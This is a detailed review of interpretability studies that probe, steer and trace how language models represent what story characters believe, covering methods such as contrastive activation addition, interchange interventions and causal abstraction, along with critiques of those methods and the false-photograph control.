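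Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations, but the two controls do not support so strong a conclusion. Shuffling the labels would have reduced accuracy to chance even if the probes relied on a confound, and a strong confound may well lie among the main directions of variation. Comparing each story with a matched version in which the character saw the change is better evidence. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy for Pythia was too low for the comparison with shuffled labels to be informative.

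Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal activity that carries it) from its content (what it represents). Reducing the activations to a few components narrows down the vehicle, but these stories do not show whether the content is Noor's belief about the milk or, as with the last-seen rule, only which milk she last saw in the pitcher.

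In the early layers, accuracy on the protagonist's belief was below chance. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. On Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy returned to chance when they stopped training the probe after fewer than ten steps. They also note that Zhu and colleagues' code replaces any accuracy below 50% with 50%. The below-chance accuracy may have occurred because versions of the same story were in both the training and held-out data. Changing either the milk in the statement or whether Noor saw the swap reverses the label, so a probe that memorised one version would tend to be wrong about the most similar versions. Keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the split would prevent this.

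### Changing the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues then made four changes to the prompt that left the character's final belief the same:

- ten random tokens before the belief statement
- an unrelated second statement, such as one about a water valve
- the words "in the end" before the statement
- a sentence in the story giving the character's initial belief

Stating the initial belief raised the probes' accuracy on the protagonist's belief. The other changes generally lowered it, including "in the end", which the researchers had expected to help. Accuracy on the facts stayed high, falling only to about 95% with the unrelated statement.

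They call the representations of other people's beliefs brittle. The unrelated statement makes the test hard, because the probe reads the last token, which in their example belongs to the sentence about the water valve. But the probes could still recover the facts from that token, so information about the first statement did reach it. The improvement from stating the initial belief is harder to interpret, because the model can then compare the statement almost word for word with a sentence in the story, "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk", and has less to infer.

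### Steering without a probe

For steering, Bortoletto and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. For a set D of stories p, each with a right completion c₊ and a wrong one c₋, it takes the average difference between the activations a at one layer:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

It then adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. The researchers computed v from questions about beliefs, and also applied it when the model had to predict the character's next action or infer a belief from an action. Each cell below gives the percentage of stories the model answered correctly in both versions, without steering, with the probe-based method of Zhu and colleagues, and with the average difference.

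| Model | Belief | Next action | Belief from action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 / 44 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 | 44 / 54 / 54 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 / 35 / 66 | 37 / 46 / 55 | 33 / 42 / 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 / 59 / 91 | 38 / 47 / 54 | 31 / 48 / 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 / 78 / 95 | 48 / 50 / 73 | 32 / 37 / 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 / 59 / 89 | 52 / 52 / 60 | 52 / 54 / 80 |

The clearest result is for Llama-2-13B-chat on beliefs. At a single layer and strength, the average difference gave 97% on true beliefs, 94% on false beliefs and 91% on both. As with Mistral, the activations must already have reflected whether the character saw the change.

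Yet this model predicted the next action correctly in both versions of only 54% of the stories. If steering had corrected the belief the model uses to predict behaviour, its action predictions should have improved more. Predicting the action also requires taking the character's desire into account, which may explain some of the errors.

Other figures in the results need more caution because the steering layer and strength often differ between scores, even for one model on one task. For Llama-2-70B, the 99% on true beliefs comes from layer 16 and the 97% on false beliefs from layer 19, so no single steered model produced both. If the researchers chose the settings on the test questions, the gains are also somewhat inflated.

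Without steering, Llama-2-7B and three of the Pythia models scored 44% on true beliefs, 44% on false beliefs and 44% on both, in all three tasks, so they never got exactly one version of a story right. A model that always named the same milk, whether or not Noor saw the swap, would get exactly one version of each story right. Most likely, these models always chose the same letter, and the correct letter was the same in both versions of a story. In that case, an increase from 44% to 54% may only mean that steering made the model choose the other letter more often.

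The researchers also tested whether steering harms performance when the event in the story changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play. They report improvements for all 12 models. But for every model, the settings and the scores with and without steering are identical to those for true beliefs. Separate sets of questions would be very unlikely to produce identical results, so these figures are not independent evidence that steering is harmless.

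### Labels that give the correct belief

All these probes are trained on labels for what the character ought to believe, which may differ from the belief the model attributes to the character. For false beliefs, the best probe on Mistral was right 76% of the time, while Mistral's own answers were right 33% of the time. If the two sets of stories are comparable, the probe and Mistral's answers disagreed in at least 43% of cases.

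In a story where Noor misses the swap, Mistral might answer that she expects almond milk while the probe outputs oat milk. Mistral may attribute the oat-milk belief to Noor without expressing it in its answer, in which case the readout is better than the answer and an inspector could use it to correct the model. Or Mistral may attribute the almond-milk belief to her, and the probe may reach the correct belief by using other information in the activations. An inspector who relied on the readout would then miss Mistral's mistake. Mistral may also attribute no belief to Noor and simply name the milk in the pitcher.

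Questions that depend on Noor's belief without mentioning it could help decide between these explanations. If Mistral attributes the oat-milk belief to her, it should predict that she will use the pitcher and be surprised when the customer complains. If it attributes the almond-milk belief, it should predict that she will go back to the fridge. If it attributes neither, its predictions need not fit either belief.

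A researcher could also replace the activations that the probe reads with those from the version where Noor sees the swap. If this changes both the predicted action and the stated belief, that would suggest that the model uses these activations to represent her belief. If neither changes, the probe has probably found something that the model does not use.

Another test could fit the probe only on stories that the model answers correctly, then apply it to stories that the model gets wrong. In Ullman's story of the transparent bag, for example, GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" although Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5's weights are not public, so the test would require an open model that makes the same mistake. If the probe also outputs "chocolate", it matches the model's error, as a readout of an attributed belief should. If it outputs "popcorn", the model may have represented the correct belief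 without expressing it, or the probe may have computed it.

The training stories for this test need rebalancing because Mistral answers 95% of true-belief stories correctly but only 33% of false-belief ones. Without rebalancing, 74% of its correct answers would come from true-belief stories, and a probe that reads only the facts would score 74%.

Just before the model answers a question, its activations contain the answer as well as any belief behind it. A probe trained with the model's own answers as labels might therefore predict the next word, or the preferred letter, without reading a belief. It would be safer to take the activations before the question appears.

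Some of Mistral's errors look like failures of expression, since it sometimes wrote the right belief beside the wrong letter. But steering along the protagonist direction hardly changed its answers, which suggests that other errors have a different cause.

### Finding a character's opinion instead of the truth

The opposite mistake is to look for what the model itself takes to be true and find a character's opinion. This happened with contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues developed to find a language model's knowledge without labels. It turns each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and fits a probe p that minimises

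[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving both a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues argued that few things other than knowledge would fit this pattern.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimise the contrast-consistent search loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be the property's value, 0 or 1, and suppose the probe assigns p(x⁺) = h to the question answered "yes" and p(x⁻) = 1 − h to the same question answered "no". The loss's first term, [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², is then (h − h)² = 0. Its second term, min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))², is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. Since the loss can't be negative, this probe fits as well as any other,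 even if h has nothing to do with truth.

They then showed that this happens in practice. They gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels produced probes that predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the researchers instead ended each text with either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random, the methods often produced probes that predicted which word had been added.

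A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified. Instead, earlier examples showed that she always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while the rest mostly gave the right answer. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

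Farquhar and colleagues add that even these probes may not detect an opinion. In the film reviews, a probe could instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" after "Alice thinks it is" matches the one at the end of the text. A probe for Noor's belief needs a precaution against this kind of word matching, because the correct statement may repeat words from an earlier sentence.

They expect the problem to persist with future methods. Predicting text from the internet requires a model to keep track of what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. Labels avoid some of the confusion, but they record what people know, and nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows. For attributed beliefs, a useful check is a story in which the protagonist and another character hold different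 false beliefs about the same thing. The output of a probe for the protagonist's beliefs should match only hers.

### What it takes to represent an attributed belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating something inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The requirements were written for a model's own beliefs, so they need some adjustment to apply to the beliefs it attributes to others.

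A readout is accurate if it is mostly right on questions that we have good reason to expect the model to get right. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. For attributed beliefs, we can start with simple stories that the model handles in both versions. High accuracy on these stories is not enough, because the probe could be detecting one of many other properties that coincide with the right answer. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

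Coherence requires the readout to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. If a probe classifies "the pitcher contains oat milk" as something Noor believes, it should classify "the pitcher contains no oat milk" as something she does not believe. When the test concerns a character's beliefs rather than facts, it should use only rephrasings that the character would recognise as equivalent. For example, the customer ordered oat milk, so "the pitcher contains oat milk" and "the pitcher contains what the customer ordered" are either both true or both false. But Noor's coworker did not hear the order and could believe one without the other.

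Coherence alone is also too weak a requirement, as contrast-consistent search illustrates. The beliefs of most people in a particular culture could satisfy it as well as the truth does.

Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. It matters most in practice, because an inspector wants to read beliefs in situations where nobody has labels. The evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found only moderately similar directions in two sets of stories, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the direction for truth differed even between plain and negated sentences about cities. Attributed beliefs should also have the same format across people, so that a probe fitted to protagonists works for the coworker too.

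The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein find this hard to test for a model's own beliefs, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would use the same belief differently. Attributed beliefs are easier to test because the story can state what the character wants. If Noor wants to serve oat milk, changing the belief the model attributes to her should change whether it predicts that she will go to the fridge. The action results for Llama-2 are some evidence of use, but they are weaker than the results for direct questions about belief.

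In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers makes a related distinction between the information a state carries and how the system uses that state. On many philosophical theories, what the state represents depends on one or both of these. Probing tests whether the state carries the information, while intervening on the state tests how the system uses it. His example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles, and when researchers changed the activations for one square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

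Chalmers also stresses that finding a proposition is not enough, because a system may represent the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. In the false-belief version of Noor's story, she wants the pitcher to contain oat milk and believes that it does, so a direction found there could encode either her desire or her belief. In the version where she sees the swap, her belief and desire differ, so a probe that reads only her desire would fail. A steering vector needs the same test, with desires that vary independently of beliefs.

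The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this redundant for a model's own beliefs, since anything that marks sentences as true can mark false ones. For attributed beliefs it should be tested separately, because a probe whose labels come from the correct answer is rewarded for being right even when the model is wrong about what the character believes.

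None of this requires the model to have a mind. Chalmers points out that a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a target for it without believing or wanting anything in the ordinary sense. A model could likewise represent Noor as believing something without having beliefs as people do.

His longer-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of the propositions that a system represents and its attitudes to them. Ordinary probes are poorly suited to this because each new proposition needs another probe. He describes a more flexible method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues. It finds names and countries separately, then detects which belong together, producing entries such as "Greg lives in Italy". A log of attributed beliefs would also need to record whose belief each entry is, so that "the pitcher contains oat milk" could appear under Noor and "the pitcher contains almond milk" under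 her coworker.

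## Tracing how a language model computes a character's belief

To trace how a model gets from a story about Noor and her coworker to an answer about what Noor thinks, researchers copy some of the model's activations from one story into its processing of another. They then check whether the answer changes as a proposed explanation predicts. A probe can show that the activations contain Noor's belief about the milk, and steering can show that a direction affects the answer, but neither explains how the model computes that answer.

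### Swapping activations between stories

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, an original and a counterfactual, and saves the activations. Then they run the original again, but replace some of its activations, such as the residual stream at one word in one layer, with those from the counterfactual. If the answer changes, the new activations carried information that affects it. Unlike a steering vector, these replacements come from the model's processing of a particular story, so they can carry information specific to that story.

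Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used such swaps to find where Llama-3-70B-Instruct handles each part of a story. In one original input, David fills a bottle with beer, and the question is about what Bob believes. The model answers "unknown" because the story never mentions Bob. In the counterfactual, Bob fills the bottle. Copying the activations at the character's name from the counterfactual into the original changed the answer to "beer". Repeating the swap at other words and layers showed that information about the character and the bottle reaches the end of the prompt first, and the word "beer" replaces it in later layers.

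This shows where the information is, but not what it is. The activations at Bob's name might carry the name itself, his place in the story or something else. To find out, researchers write down an algorithm that the model might be using and test it against the network, an approach called causal abstraction.

The algorithm is a short program with intermediate variables. The researchers pair one variable, A, with the activations F that they think hold it, and make the same swap in both. They run the program on the original input o but give A the value it would have on the counterfactual c, and they run the network on o with F copied from c. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of N pairs on which the two outputs match:

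accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[network(o, F from c) = program(o, A from c)]

The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means the activations behave as the variable does on all these pairs. But a high score means little if the program predicts the counterfactual's answer, because copying activations that already contain that answer would have the same effect. A test is much more informative when the program predicts an answer that is wrong for both inputs.

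### Beer in the bottle, coffee in the cup

In a typical story from Prakash and colleagues, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes a container holds, the right answer is "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle, because she did not see Bob fill the bottle. The prompt gives the rules in advance, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe.

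The researchers wrote their own stories because the swaps require changing one element at a time without making the story incoherent. They drew on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions correctly when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 92% when it did. (Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% and 9%.) Each swap test used 80 pairs of stories for which the model answers correctly, so the results describe only how the model reaches correct answers.

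The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues propose relies on the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second. The model represents each of these with an order label. It then answers the question about Carla and the cup in four steps:

1. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup beside coffee's own label. It does the same for Bob and the bottle at the word "beer".
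2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their labels, "second character" and "second container", to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the end of the prompt find the drink with matching labels and fetch that drink's label, "second drink".
4. Attention heads in later layers find the drink with this label and fetch the word itself, "coffee".

A question about Carla and the bottle would combine "second character" with "first container", which matches neither drink.

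The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, and compare them to following a pointer in a computer program. Attention heads are well suited to this. A head computes a vector q from the residual stream at the current position and a vector k from the residual stream at each earlier position. The weight it gives to an earlier position is

α ∝ exp(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the two vectors. If both positions hold a copy of the same label, q·k can be large, and the head then draws mainly on that earlier position and copies what is stored beside the label.

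A language model processes the word "coffee" before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that labels let it store information for later without working out the answer to every possible question.

### A swap that produces neither answer

To test step 4, the researchers asked about Carla and the cup in two inputs. The original is the story above, where the answer is "coffee". The counterfactual reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla first fills her cup with tea, then Bob fills his bottle with something else, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the residual stream at the last word position from the counterfactual into the original.

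If that position already holds the finished answer, the model should now output "tea". If it holds only an order label, the label is "first drink", since tea comes first in the counterfactual. The model should then output "beer", the first drink in the original story, even though that is the wrong answer to both inputs.

The model did output "beer" when the researchers made the swap at any layer from 34 to 52. When they made it at layer 56 or later, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases. So the activations at the end of the prompt seem to encode the drink's place in the story first, and the drink itself only a few layers later. The "beer" output is hard to explain any other way, because the copied activations contained nothing about beer.

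For step 1, they used a counterfactual that differed only in the order of the two sentences about pouring drinks. They copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the counterfactual to the same words in the original, which swapped the labels stored at those words. A question about Carla should then lead to "beer", because the labels for the second character and container are now stored there. The model gave this answer most reliably when the swap was in layers 33 to 38.

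In another test, which had a built-in control, the researchers swapped the activations at the characters and containers in the story, where all copies of their labels originate. According to the algorithm, this should change the copies at both the drinks and the end of the prompt, so they would still match and the answer would stay "coffee". If the researchers hold the activations at the drinks fixed, only the copies at the end of the prompt should change, and the answer should become "beer". The model switched to "beer" for layers 20 to 34 when they held the activations at the drinks fixed, but did not do so reliably when they let those activations change.

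Together, the swaps give this sequence for Llama-3-70B:

| Information | Where it is | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| labels of characters and containers | at their words in the story | 20 to 34 |
| copies of those labels, and the drink's own label | at the drink's word | 33 to 38 |
| label of the right drink | at the end of the prompt | 34 to 52 |
| the right drink itself | at the end of the prompt | 56 onwards |

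A whole residual stream vector may carry many things besides the label. The researchers therefore also looked for a smaller set of directions that would have the same effect, and replaced only those:

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

Here h_o and h_c are the vectors from the original and the counterfactual, I is the identity matrix, and W keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. In the tests of step 4, replacing only this part worked in the same layers as replacing the whole vector.

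### When Bob can see Carla

In some of the stories, Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his, so Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. To trace how the model uses this information, Prakash and colleagues paired a story in which one character cannot see the other with a story in which he can, and looked for swaps that changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

Replacing the activations at the sentences about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Neither replacement worked alone in the layers between, but replacing both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards.

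The researchers explain the gap with a third lookup. In the middle layers, the model has one copy of a label at the sentence about Bob's view and another at the question. The lookup fails when only one copy is replaced, because the two labels no longer match, whereas replacing both gives a new matching pair. This explanation fits the results well, though a gradual transfer of information over several layers might produce a similar gap.

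Prakash and colleagues think this lookup probably fetches Carla's order label, which would let a question about Bob lead to the drink that Carla poured. When they blocked the attention heads at the visibility sentence from using earlier sentences, the swaps worked less often, as expected if those sentences supply the label. But they acknowledge that they cannot determine what the lookup fetches from stories with only two characters.

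### Other stories and longer lists

Nobody in the restaurant stories has a false belief. Each container gets one drink, and a character either knows what it is or has no belief about it. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. They found the label of the right answer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59, close to where they found them for the restaurant stories. They call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all their tests on the BigToM stories.

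The directions that carry the labels differed considerably between the two sets of stories, even though the steps seemed the same. This is a problem for a general-purpose readout, because a probe fitted to restaurant stories could fail on Noor's story even if the model uses the same algorithm for both.

The same swaps gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer when no character saw another. The swaps suggested that Qwen used the same algorithm there. None of the models answered reliably when some characters could see others, so the researchers did not trace that case.

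Order labels also become less reliable as lists get longer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model could find an item by copying activations from one prompt into another. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the counterfactual prompt, the second person is Ann, who loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the counterfactual prompt into the original. If those activations carry a place in the order, the answer should become "jam", the second item. If they carry Ann's name, it should become "ale", and if they point directly to the word "pie", it should become "pie".

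When Gemma-2-2B was given lists of 20 people, order largely determined its answers near the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% of them in the middle. There the model relied more on the name or on a direct pointer, and when it used order, it often chose a nearby item. A description based on order alone matched the model's probabilities slightly worse than one that treated every item as equally likely (0.44 compared with 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match). A description that combined order, name and pointer scored 0.95. The algorithm of Prakash and colleagues therefore probably does not fully explain how a model handles a story with a large cast.

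### A store for values and a selector for whose they are

When a character's belief conflicts with the facts, a model must also keep the two apart. Steele and colleagues studied this with texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or simply "The cup is". They conclude that the computation has two separate parts: a slot that holds a colour, and a selector at the end of the prompt that determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one.

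They found both parts with distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions while leaving the model unchanged. To find the slot, they searched for directions that carry the colour. Suppose that in one text Anna believes the cup is blue, and in another she believes it is red. Copying only the activations along these directions from the second text into the first should change the model's answer from "blue" to "red".

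The researchers trained one set of directions on stated beliefs such as Anna's and another on beliefs that the model has to infer, such as Carol's in the painted-cup task. They then used each set on the other kind of text and measured

transfer = effect on the other kind of belief / effect on its own kind

with random directions as the zero point. In base models the transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97. These models therefore seem to put an attributed colour in much the same place whether the text states the belief or only implies it. The overlap was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where directions trained on stated beliefs had a transfer of only 0.47 to inferred ones, though it was 0.89 the other way.

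Inferred and stated beliefs still differ in how the colour gets into the slot. As the behavioural tests showed, changing which painter Carol saw nearly always changed the answer when the model had to infer her belief. For stated beliefs, a sentence about who saw what changed none of Qwen's answers and only 5% of Mistral-7B's. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model looks up an inferred belief in a way similar to the lookup that Prakash and colleagues found, and writes a stated belief into the slot directly. This is plausible, but they changed only the text in this test, so it does not show where in the model the lookup happens.

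They also tested giving a model both kinds of information. When a text stated a character's belief about an object's colour and the character then saw somebody repaint the object, GPT-4o-mini reported the new colour 91% of the time. If the character did not see the repainting, the model reported the stated colour 84% of the time. If the character saw the repainting but the text then restated the belief, the model always reported the stated colour.

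The slot does not separate beliefs from facts, so changing a believed colour also changed answers about the real one, and directions trained on the real colour also changed answers about beliefs. Steele and colleagues report 89 to 95% transfer, although their average for OLMo-2-7B is 87%.

To find the selector, the researchers used another swap. The models usually complete "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers took a slice of activations from a text about somebody's belief that a different object has a different colour, say green, and inserted it at the end of the question about the cup. The model should answer "green" if the slice carried a colour, and "blue", Anna's belief, if the slice selected beliefs over facts. It answered "blue" in every case where it had been giving the real colour. When the model had been answering with Anna's belief, a slice from a text about reality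 switched its answer to the real colour.

The selector for beliefs and the selector for reality seem to be largely separate. Each had at most 28% of the other's effect, just under the 30% limit that the researchers had set before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2. One control failed in the Qwen models. Inserting a belief slice when the model is already answering with the belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer, so the inserted activations differ somewhat from what these models would normally produce at that point.

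### Why a reading taken mid-story may find nothing

These results suggest that models work out a character's belief when a question calls for it, rather than keeping a running list of what each character believes. In the restaurant story, the labels that link Carla, the cup and coffee are present before the question, but the model combines them into an answer only when the question mentions Carla and the cup. Someone who inspects the activations before the question may find these labels but no representation of the belief itself.

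Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found the same pattern for plain facts. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, give instructions such as putting a watch into Box 1, and end with "Box 1 contains the". At the final word, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But probes that predicted which box an object was in were less than 30% accurate for objects mentioned in the prompt, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes at the earlier instructions could not recover the updated contents of the boxes either. The model seems to collect the relevant information once it reaches the question, although linear probes might miss a record of the boxes' contents stored in a more complicated form.

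The Othello network that Chalmers discusses does keep such a record, probably because it needs the state of the board at every step to determine which moves are legal, whereas a language model rarely needs the contents of all seven boxes to predict the next word.

Attention heads can only draw on earlier positions, so the activations at "coffee" cannot reflect a later sentence in which Bob turns out to have been watching. If the model represents Bob as knowing about the coffee, it must do so at a later word.

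This helps explain why probes could read beliefs at all. Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues read the activations after a statement such as "the pitcher contains oat milk", which gives the model something to compare with the story. Before the question appears, the model may not have computed the belief. This complicates the earlier suggestion to read the activations at that point, so that the probe cannot simply pick up the answer. One could instead read them between the two lookups, but in Llama-3-70B the activations at the end of the prompt then hold only a label such as "second drink". A probe trained to recognise coffee could miss it, and an inspector would have to check the story to see which drink came second.

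Steele and colleagues also found that, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour words could identify with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, in every layer from 1 to 28. However, the slot directions affect both kinds of answer, and the parts of the model that choose between them act at the end of the question. The probe result alone could therefore easily mislead an inspector into concluding that the model separates beliefs from facts at the colour words.

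Tracing has a practical advantage over probing because a known mechanism can predict mistakes nobody has tested for. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object suppresses that object for every box, not only the one named. They therefore predicted that if a hat is in Box 3 and a model is told to remove it from Box 0, the model would leave the hat out of Box 3's contents. This happened in 84% of cases for CodeLlama-13B and 49% for Llama-3.1-70B. In false-belief stories, somebody usually takes an object from one place and puts it in another, so a similar fault could produce wrong answers about beliefs.

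### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Matching a program's variables to a network requires a mapping between them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) object that the test becomes meaningless if the mapping is too flexible. They prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every network that performs a task fits every algorithm for that task. The proof needs further assumptions, chiefly that different inputs never produce identical activations. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough mapping can in effect contain a list of which change produces which answer.

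They also showed this in practice, with sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for this task achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping. The mapping failed on names that were not in its training examples, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on the trained model.

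Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the mapping to linear functions where there is reason to think the model represents the information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support because it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation for such a variable. But researchers have mostly looked for linear ones.

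This objection largely does not apply to the main results of Prakash and colleagues. They replaced whole residual stream vectors, so they trained no mapping that could have supplied the answer "beer". Steele and colleagues did train a mapping, but they limited it to a few linear directions, tested it on new items and compared every effect with that of random directions. They also rely on patterns that the mapping was not trained to produce, such as the effect of belief directions on answers about reality.

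A newer paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear mappings can also mislead. The researchers invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a man takes the verb "is" and a woman takes "are", and made Pythia-1B appear to contain a variable for it. Their mapping combined a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that changes the verb. Swaps along the combined direction then changed the verb according to the person's gender, although the model normally makes no such connection. This mapping was slightly more flexible than the one Steele and colleagues used. Mappings of the more restricted kind worked less well, but the paper proves that they can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

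One way to expose such an illusion is to remove the directions and see whether the model still performs the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found two directions that seemed to control whether the model carries a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Removing them lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. OLMo-2-7B relied much more on the selectors that Steele and colleagues found. Removing the belief selector reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, and removing the reality selector reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

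The evidence for the slot is weaker, because Steele and colleagues report this removal test only for the selectors. Directions that only push the next word towards a colour would also affect answers about both belief and reality, and they could explain the overlap between stated and inferred beliefs.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and predicted actions

Steele and colleagues also studied nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, but each result comes from a single model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, slot directions trained on ordinary beliefs transferred to nested beliefs at 0.90, and those trained on nested beliefs transferred to ordinary ones at 1.00. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a separate selector for nested beliefs, and neither selector worked for the other kind of belief. If these results hold in other models, an inspector could look for the content of a nested belief in the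 same place as that of an ordinary belief, but would need a separate readout to identify who holds the belief and whose belief it is about.

The texts in both studies are short and follow fixed templates, and nearly all the questions ask directly what a character believes. Neither study tests whether the model uses the belief it computes to predict what the character will do. This matters because the beliefs GPT-4o stated and the actions it predicted were often inconsistent in experiments by Muchovej and colleagues. Researchers could test the connection by using a swap to change the drink Carla believes is in her cup, then checking whether the model predicts that she will serve it to a customer who ordered coffee.

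Nothing in the proposed algorithm has to be about minds, either. The same order labels and lookups could answer a question about what Carla poured. Sahin and colleagues also found attention heads that respond to outdated photographs as well as to outdated beliefs.

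## Testing whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs

An outdated photograph resembles a false belief. If somebody photographs the marble in the basket and Anne then moves it, the picture still shows it in the basket, just as Sally still thinks it is there. To predict what Sally will do, a language model might therefore use a mechanism that handles any record of how things used to be. A researcher who found that mechanism using stories about people could easily mistake it for one specific to beliefs. To test for this, researchers give the model matched texts, some that involve a mind and some that don't, and see whether the same components produce the answers. Psychologists have made this comparison in people since 1990.

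### The false-photograph control

Deborah Zaitchik designed the false-photograph task for children, and brain researchers later adapted it for adults. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia photographs an ice cream van in front of a pond, the van moves to the market place, and the reader must say where the van is in the picture. In the matching belief story, Julia sees the van go towards the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, and the reader must say where she will look for it. Both stories require the reader to ignore where the van is now, but only the belief story requires thinking about what someone believes.

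Sahin and colleagues summarise brain-scan studies showing that the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to photographs, maps or signs with the same content. *Taking common ground into account* found the same difference on both sides of the brain and in two regions near the midline. Researchers now use this contrast to locate a person's theory-of-mind regions, as *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* did in 2026.

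Researchers disagree about what causes the difference. In *False belief vs. false photographs*, Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) ask whether the contrast measures theory of mind or working memory. People have a lot of practice thinking about beliefs and hardly any with outdated photographs, so the photograph stories may be harder to keep in mind. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as working memory load rises. Callejas and colleagues therefore suggest that the photograph stories may lower the region's activity, in which case it need not be specialised for beliefs.

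Evidence from brain damage also counts against a specialised region. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* gave 11 patients with brain lesions a false-belief test and a closely matched photograph test. Patients with a selective impairment on false beliefs were also impaired on photographs, and those who could still do one test could do the other. With only 11 patients, the study could have missed rare cases in which only one ability is lost.

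The control is also imperfect because an outdated photograph isn't really false. It correctly shows where the van was when Julia took it, whereas Julia's belief is about where the van is now. An outdated sign is a closer match to her belief, because it too is meant to describe the present.

### The same contrast in language models

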